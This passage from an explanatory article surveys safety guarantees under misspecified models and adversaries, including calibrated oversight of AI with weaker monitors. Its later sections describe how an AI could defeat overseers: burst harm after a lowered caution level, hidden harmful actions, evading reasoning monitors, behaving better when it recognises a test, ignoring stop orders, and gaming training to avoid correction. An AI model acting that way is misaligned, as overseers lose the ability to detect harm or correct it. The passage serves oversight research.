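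The learner can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and sufficiently simple class. It runs exponential weights over the policies in the class and learns from the mentor's answers to occasional questions. It also asks before taking an action if it has never seen the mentor take that action in a close enough situation. Exponential weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the damage from each one.

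In the 2025 version, the total expected damage compared with the mentor falls roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, a million rounds would require about 32,000 questions if n = 1 and over 500,000 if n = 10. Plaut and colleagues also prove that, in environments with a fixed rule for moving between states, such a learner's average reward approaches the mentor's. They compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate path, so a learner that entered Hell could not meet this standard just by doing as well as possible there.

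The hypothesis class must contain the mentor's policy but need not contain the environment. This is easier for a designer to arrange, at least if the mentor is a program. The catastrophe bound also holds when an opponent chooses each situation after seeing the whole history, provided the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter standard of simplicity. But the opponent must respect local generalisation, because if it can make a familiar-looking situation catastrophic, the learner won't know to ask the mentor.

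### A threshold that learns from its errors

In many control problems, engineers don't know exactly how dangerous an action is or what a safe response would be, so they train neural networks to estimate both. A fixed threshold for switching to the safe response may be too lax in situations the training data didn't cover. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) adjust the threshold during use with conformal inference, a family of methods that use a predictor's past errors to set a margin around its next prediction.

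Their filter lets the main policy act only if the estimated safety of its action exceeds a basic threshold by the current margin. After each step, it checks whether the estimate was too optimistic by more than the margin. If so, it records an error and updates a setting a:

new a = old a + λ × (α − 1 if there was an error, or α − 0 if not)

Here α is the target error rate and λ is the step size. A lower value of a makes the margin larger, and when a is close to zero, the margin is infinite. The main policy then loses control and no error is possible. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

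total errors ≤ α × T + (starting a + λ)/λ

With α = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.05, there can be at most 506 errors in 10,000 steps. The bound doesn't depend on where the data come from, so it holds even against an opponent who knows the filter.

However, it covers only the long-run error rate, and a single error may be fatal. An opponent can also hold back errors and then cause many in a row. By our calculation, if the estimates are never too optimistic for the first 1,900 steps, a rises to 1. The margin then stays at zero through about the next 100 errors, even if they are consecutive.

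An error here is an overestimate by the neural network, which may or may not lead to a collision. Huriot and colleagues don't certify that the fallback is safe, and they call the result a soft guarantee. In two simulated driving tasks, there were fewer safety violations with the filter than with a fixed threshold, especially in conditions unlike the training data.

### When a wrong model is safe enough

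A false model does no harm to safety if its errors all point the same way. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, study a learner that starts with a set of possible results for each action, explores only where every result is safe, and uses what it learns to shrink the sets. Their proofs assume that each set contains the true result. They point out that safety requires less than this:

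worst danger in the model's set ≥ true danger, for every state and action

Danger here measures how soon the system could be forced to break a safety constraint. If the inequality holds everywhere, the learner stays within part of the truly safe region, even if none of the outcomes it considers ever occurs. Like a partial hypothesis, the model has to be right about only one thing. But the learner can't verify the inequality by experiment, because that would mean trying the dangerous actions.

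A learner that is too pessimistic stops learning. In one of Yang and colleagues' simulations, the learner needed an upper limit on how sharply the effects of its actions could differ between nearby states. The true value was 1.73. With a limit of 1.73 or 1.90, the learner eventually explored the whole safe region. With a limit of 2.00, which is 16% too high, it explored only about 1% of that region.

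In principle, the set of possible results can include everything an opponent might do. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, model the adversary explicitly and prove that the learner's average violation of its safety constraint tends to zero. The total violation can keep growing, and the system resets after every episode, so the result doesn't address irreversible harm. It also requires a well-calibrated model, and the algorithm chooses the adversary's policy during learning, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real opponent.

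### How an opponent can attack a handover

An opponent may be able to do harm without setting off the trigger. A Simplex decision module, for example, checks for unsafe states, so it won't react to an opponent who makes a car waste fuel. If the trigger is a statistical test of the learner's losses, an opponent who cheats less in each round can win more in total before the test detects the cheating.

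An opponent may also set off the trigger on purpose. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes drones that switch to a basic safety controller when they detect a fault or an attack. This protects the drone, but an attacker who only wants to stop it from doing its job may already have succeeded. An opponent of the Golden Handcuffs agent could keep triggering handovers by creating simple, unprecedented events. The limit on safety handovers ensures that the agent eventually regains control, but it applies only if the opponent's behaviour is in the agent's hypothesis class.

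How much a learner loses from a forced handover depends on the fallback policy. In the guessing game, the fallback earns the maximin value, so the opponent can only stop the learner from earning more than that. In other games, the opponent may profit from the learner's caution.

An opponent willing to wait can also exploit the rule for returning control. An earlier section described a learner that lost 22 rounds to the countering opponent before its test rejected its class. Suppose this learner tosses a fair coin for 100 rounds after each rejection, then restarts with its old class and a new test. The opponent can win 22 rounds every time, or about 1,800 over 10,000 rounds. If the learner instead doubles the waiting period after each rejection, it loses only 154 rounds. The drawback is that, against an honest opponent, each false alarm makes the learner toss coins for twice as long as the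 previous one did.

Finally, an opponent can attack the fallback itself. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. A fault that crashes the operating system they share with the advanced controller can therefore remove all protection. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to run them on a separate processor. *S3A*'s own decision module also monitors the computer's state for signs of intrusion, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted controller.

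Handing over to a human mentor doesn't always prevent harm. An opponent can deceive the mentor, exhaust them with requests, or steer the learner into a position where even the mentor's best action is harmful. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that their agent might create a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who later takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

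## What do these methods offer for overseeing AI systems?

Misspecification can affect AI oversight in two ways. First, an AI that tries to learn what people want may rely on a wrong model of how people behave. Second, the people who supervise an AI are also learners, and the AI may respond strategically to their methods.

### Inferring goals from a wrong model of people

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour. To do this, the AI needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A common one is Boltzmann rationality:

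probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

A person with a high β almost always picks the best option, and a person with β = 0 picks at random.

In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned that an AI with the wrong model of human behaviour can badly misjudge what people want. For example, a student may study every night to pass an exam. An AI whose model leaves out long-term plans would conclude that the student enjoys studying, and observing more evenings would make it more certain.

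Even a small error about how people weigh the future can matter. Suppose someone pays 980, the most they are willing to pay, for a benefit worth b a month, starting next month. If they value each month's benefit at γ times the previous month's, the whole stream is worth

b × γ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.98, the benefit must be worth 20 a month to the person. An AI that assumes γ = 0.99 infers a value of only 9.9 a month. If the benefit later costs 15 a month to keep, the AI would cancel it, although the person would rather pay.

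*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far people's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the AI infers the wrong goal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders.

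They prove that if the assumed γ is wrong by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if the AI is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to the person's actions. This is because some goals combine large costs and benefits that almost cancel, like the price and the monthly benefit in the example. If both were a thousand times larger, a tiny error in γ could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

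These are worst cases, and an AI could avoid them by excluding such goals from its hypothesis class. But then it would have to be sure that the person's real goal was still in the class. Some errors are harmless. For example, if the AI assumes the wrong β, it infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems shows that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred goal. For example, someone who picks tea over coffee 50.5% of the time seems to prefer tea, but at 49.5% they would seem to prefer coffee. This result is less alarming than the one about γ, because a person who is almost indifferent loses little if the AI guesses wrong, at least while the environment stays the same.

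Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but identify assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, that a single reward fits best, is usually false, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether another normally holds.

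A better behavioural model would help, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic model will be completely free of misspecification. The AI also can't learn the behavioural model from the same data alone, because a person who picks tea may like tea and choose well, or like coffee and choose badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that favouring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the right one. The AI may also be wrong about which options the person had, a problem studied in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). If it doesn't know that there is no cake left, it may wrongly infer that someone who takes an apple prefers apples to cake.

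### When a confident AI stops deferring

An AI that is sure of the wrong goal may also ignore attempts to correct it. Suppose an AI gives probability p to its plan being good for the user, and assumes that the user gives the right order 90% of the time. If the user orders it to stop, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the plan is good = p/(1 − p) × 0.1/0.9

With p = 0.8, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.44 to 1, so the AI stops. With p = 0.999, the odds are still 111 to 1 after the order. If the user's errors are independent, this AI will ignore three stop orders and obey the fourth. An AI will never obey if every hypothesis in its class implies that the plan is good.

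In 2017 Smitha Milli and colleagues showed that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can serve them better than one that always obeys. They also studied how the robot's performance degrades when its model leaves out something the person cares about, and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience. In 2018 Ryan Carey gave examples in which a mistake in the set of possible rewards removes an AI's incentive to follow a shutdown order. He argued that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified component. The Simplex architecture from control engineering applies the same principle.

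Andreea Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a robot should estimate how well its hypotheses explain what a person does. If no hypothesis explains a person's correction well, the robot treats this as a sign that its hypothesis class is missing something and changes its beliefs only slightly. In the Boltzmann model, this means estimating a low β, which flattens the likelihood much as a small learning rate does in a tempered posterior.

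This stops the robot from drawing the wrong conclusion, but it can make an AI less obedient. If the AI decides that the user's orders are right only half the time, it learns nothing from a stop order, and the odds stay at 999 to 1. An AI that finds the user's behaviour hard to explain should therefore also lower its confidence in its own plan, or hand control to the user.

### Letting observed harm set the level of caution

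An overseer can avoid modelling the AI's goals at all. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a method in which weaker but trusted evaluators constrain a stronger AI. The system repeats these steps:

1. The AI proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. The list always includes a baseline action that the designers consider safe, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person.
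2. Each overseer, which may be a smaller AI model or a simple rule, scores every action. An action's penalty Δ is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's, ignoring signs.
3. The system carries out the action with the highest U − λΔ, or the baseline if there is a tie. Here λ is the current level of caution.
4. The system observes the loss ℓ, a number between 0 (no harm) and 1, and sets new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of harm and η is the step size.

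The overseers don't have to agree on what the AI should do. But the penalty depends only on the size of the difference from the baseline, so an action that looks much safer than the baseline gets the same penalty as one that looks more dangerous by the same amount.

Suppose an action has a utility of 0.9 and the baseline has 0.3, and ten overseers each give the action a score that differs from the baseline's by 0.1. The penalty is 1, so the system switches to the baseline once λ reaches 0.6. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015.

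Let λ̄ be the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. If the baseline never causes harm, λ can't rise after it passes λ̄, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. Adding up the updates over n rounds gives

total loss ≤ α × n + (λ̄ − starting λ)/η + 1

With λ̄ = 0.6, a starting value of 0 and 300 rounds, the bound is 15 + 2 + 1 = 18 harmful actions. The proof makes no assumption about how the AI behaves or which situations arise, so the bound holds even if the AI knows the method and tries to make it fail. This bound is in the same family as the one for the safety filter of Huriot and colleagues.

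As with that filter, an AI could behave well until λ was far below zero and then cause harm many times in a row. Overman and Bayati prevent this in their main experiment by never letting λ fall below zero, which doesn't weaken the bound. We calculate that an AI in the example could then cause harm at most three times in a row, and the system would have to choose the baseline 18 times before the AI could do so again.

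### How well did the overseers do?

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the lowest-effort patch served as the baseline. For about half of the problems, the researchers secretly instructed the model to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project. After each choice, the controller received feedback on whether the chosen patch contained a planted flaw.

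We calculated the last column of the table ourselves. It shows the share of problems a system without overseers would have solved by choosing at random between the baseline and the most thorough patch, with the odds set to give the same rate of flaws.

| Rule | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
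| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws was close to the target each time, as the theorem predicts. But the overseers' reviews led to at most about four more solved problems out of 300 than random choice did. The controller can hit its target even if the overseers are poor judges, because it raises λ whenever a flaw gets through. The results therefore show that the calibration works, but are weak evidence that the overseers could recognise the flaws.

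The method also came close to its target with other models when it used ten overseers. With GPT-5.4 as the main model and GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers, a target of 5% led to a rate of 4.7% with ten overseers and 7.1% with one.

In another test, the share of problems with a planted flaw jumped from 20% to 80% after 100 problems, then returned to 20% after another 100. The method had a target of 5% and let through flaws in 6.1% of the middle 100 problems. A majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through flaws in 18.2% of them, because its threshold adapted too slowly.

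The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text adventures in which players can gain by behaving badly. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed avoidable ethical violations in 21.5% of steps when unconstrained and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward averaged 55.5. Always taking the action with the fewest violations earned 35.0. Mixing that rule with the unconstrained one to get 12.7% violations would have earned roughly 46, so the five Haiku overseers, each responsible for one ethical concern, seem to have helped more here. However, Sonnet 4.5 also judged which actions were violations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the AI and the judge disagree.

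The theorem covers an AI that chooses when to cause harm in response to λ, but neither experiment tested such an AI.

### What the calibrated method takes for granted

The method assumes that the baseline is harmless. The proof still works if the baseline causes some harm, as long as its average loss over every short stretch of rounds is no higher than α. But if deferring to a person causes harm 10% of the time and the target is 5%, λ keeps rising until the system always defers, even if some of the AI's own proposals would have been safer. An opponent who can make the baseline harmful can therefore defeat the method.

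The baseline also has to come from a source the AI can't corrupt. In the software experiment, the AI wrote the baseline patch, and the patch was safe only because the researchers never told the AI to put a flaw in it.

The bound also depends on how well the overseers distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If the penalty in the example were 0.01 instead of 1, λ̄ would be 60, and the bound would allow 216 harmful actions in 300 rounds. If the overseers gave a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no level of caution would rule it out. The designers also need to limit the utilities the AI can assign, because otherwise it could make λ̄ arbitrarily large.

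The most demanding assumption is that the system observes losses truthfully. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee still holds, with a looser bound, under delays and random errors. If the system learns of each loss at most D rounds late, the bound on total loss rises by only D. Random errors that average zero raise the average loss by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. But if someone can choose to shift each reported loss by up to σ in either direction, the average loss can stay σ above the target forever. For an AI that can make a harmful action look harmless, σ is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

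Partial concealment is also serious. If the AI hides 90% of its harmful actions, the controller will hold the reported rate at 5% while the true rate can reach 50%. An overseer may not know when it has lost a round, unlike a player in the guessing game, where both players can see who won.

Finally, this bound, like the one for the safety filter, limits only the long-run rate of harm. With a 1% target, an AI trying to do damage could choose the 100 or so worst opportunities in every 10,000 and still meet the target, because each counts as a loss of at most 1. Overman and Bayati accept that the method isn't well suited to rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with checks on individual actions.

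### Bounding harm with a posterior

A method that learns only from observed losses can't respond to a catastrophe until one has happened. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and co-workers ask whether an overseer could instead use its hypotheses about the world to predict the risk of each action. Each hypothesis gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The overseer doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so it needs an upper limit on the probability of harm that the true one gives.

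The argument uses Ville's inequality again. If the data come from the true theory, then 1 divided by its posterior probability behaves like the capital of a gambler making fair bets, so

Pr(the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ × its prior) ≤ δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the following bound then holds at all times and for every proposed action:

true probability of harm ≤ max over theories of [posterior × predicted probability of harm] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

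Suppose the true theory has a prior of at least 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so the denominator is 0.0005. One theory has a posterior of 99.9%, and under it the risk of harm is one in a million. The only other theory has a posterior of 0.1%, and under it the risk is 50%. The bound is 0.001 × 0.5 / 0.0005 = 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1, so a cautious overseer would block the action. If further evidence reduces the second theory's posterior to one in a million, the bound falls to 0.2%, which comes from the first theory.

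A stricter calculation uses the highest risk predicted by any theory whose posterior is above a threshold smaller than 0.0005. It gives 50% at first, because the rival theory's posterior is still above the threshold, and one in a million once the evidence has pushed that posterior below it.

This method can block an action that has never caused harm, and it needs neither a harmless track record nor a truthful report of past losses. It needs some kind of truthful data and a way to compute each theory's predictions. It also assumes that the class contains a true theory with a nonzero prior. If that prior is zero, the bound's denominator is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. The safety proof for the Golden Handcuffs agent does not need this assumption.

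Strategic behaviour alone doesn't invalidate the Bayesian bound, since a theory can describe an AI that anticipates the overseer's reactions. But finding a true theory is difficult because the AI may be more complex than the overseer. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, tried to model a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked another company's systems, and found that even a refined model could not generate the discoveries that drove the attack.

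The two approaches could be combined. Overman and Bayati allow any numerical score as an overseer, so a Bayesian estimate of harm could be one of the scores in their penalty. If the theories were all false, the estimate might be useless, but the calibrated bound on the average loss would still hold as long as its own assumptions did. However, the bound would not help the Bayesian estimate prevent a first catastrophe.

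### Do AI systems respond to the overseer's method?

Recent models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The research group Neo Research also found evaluation awareness in two other companies' models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

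One small experiment suggests that some models both recognise a test and behave differently because of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The work covers a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

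If such a gap is common, an overseer can't treat test results as a fair sample of what the AI will do in use. The rate could be 7% in tests the AI recognises as tests and nearly five times as high elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

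The same problem affects the calibrated method if its designers tune λ during testing and then leave it fixed. An AI that behaved well in tests would push λ towards zero, and the overseer would apply little caution afterwards. The proof requires the system to keep updating λ from losses in actual use. The overseer then doesn't have to assume that the AI behaves the same way in tests and in use, but it does have to detect real harm when it happens.

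Training gives an AI another opportunity to influence what the overseer learns. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons, unprompted, about how its current actions might affect later training updates, for example that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely in future. They found this in ordinary behavioural tests that didn't mention training.

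A strategic agent needs this kind of reasoning because the training process is a learner whose updates depend on what the AI does. GLM-5.3's reasoning suggests that it was protecting the goals its developers intended, so this isn't evidence that it aims to make training fail. But Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so avoid correction.

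Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming during reinforcement learning. Metagaming is OpenAI's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the model's scenario. OpenAI says metagaming isn't harmful in itself, but is a prerequisite for getting around safeguards based on monitoring or training. Models may also stop expressing it in their written reasoning as training continues. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model.
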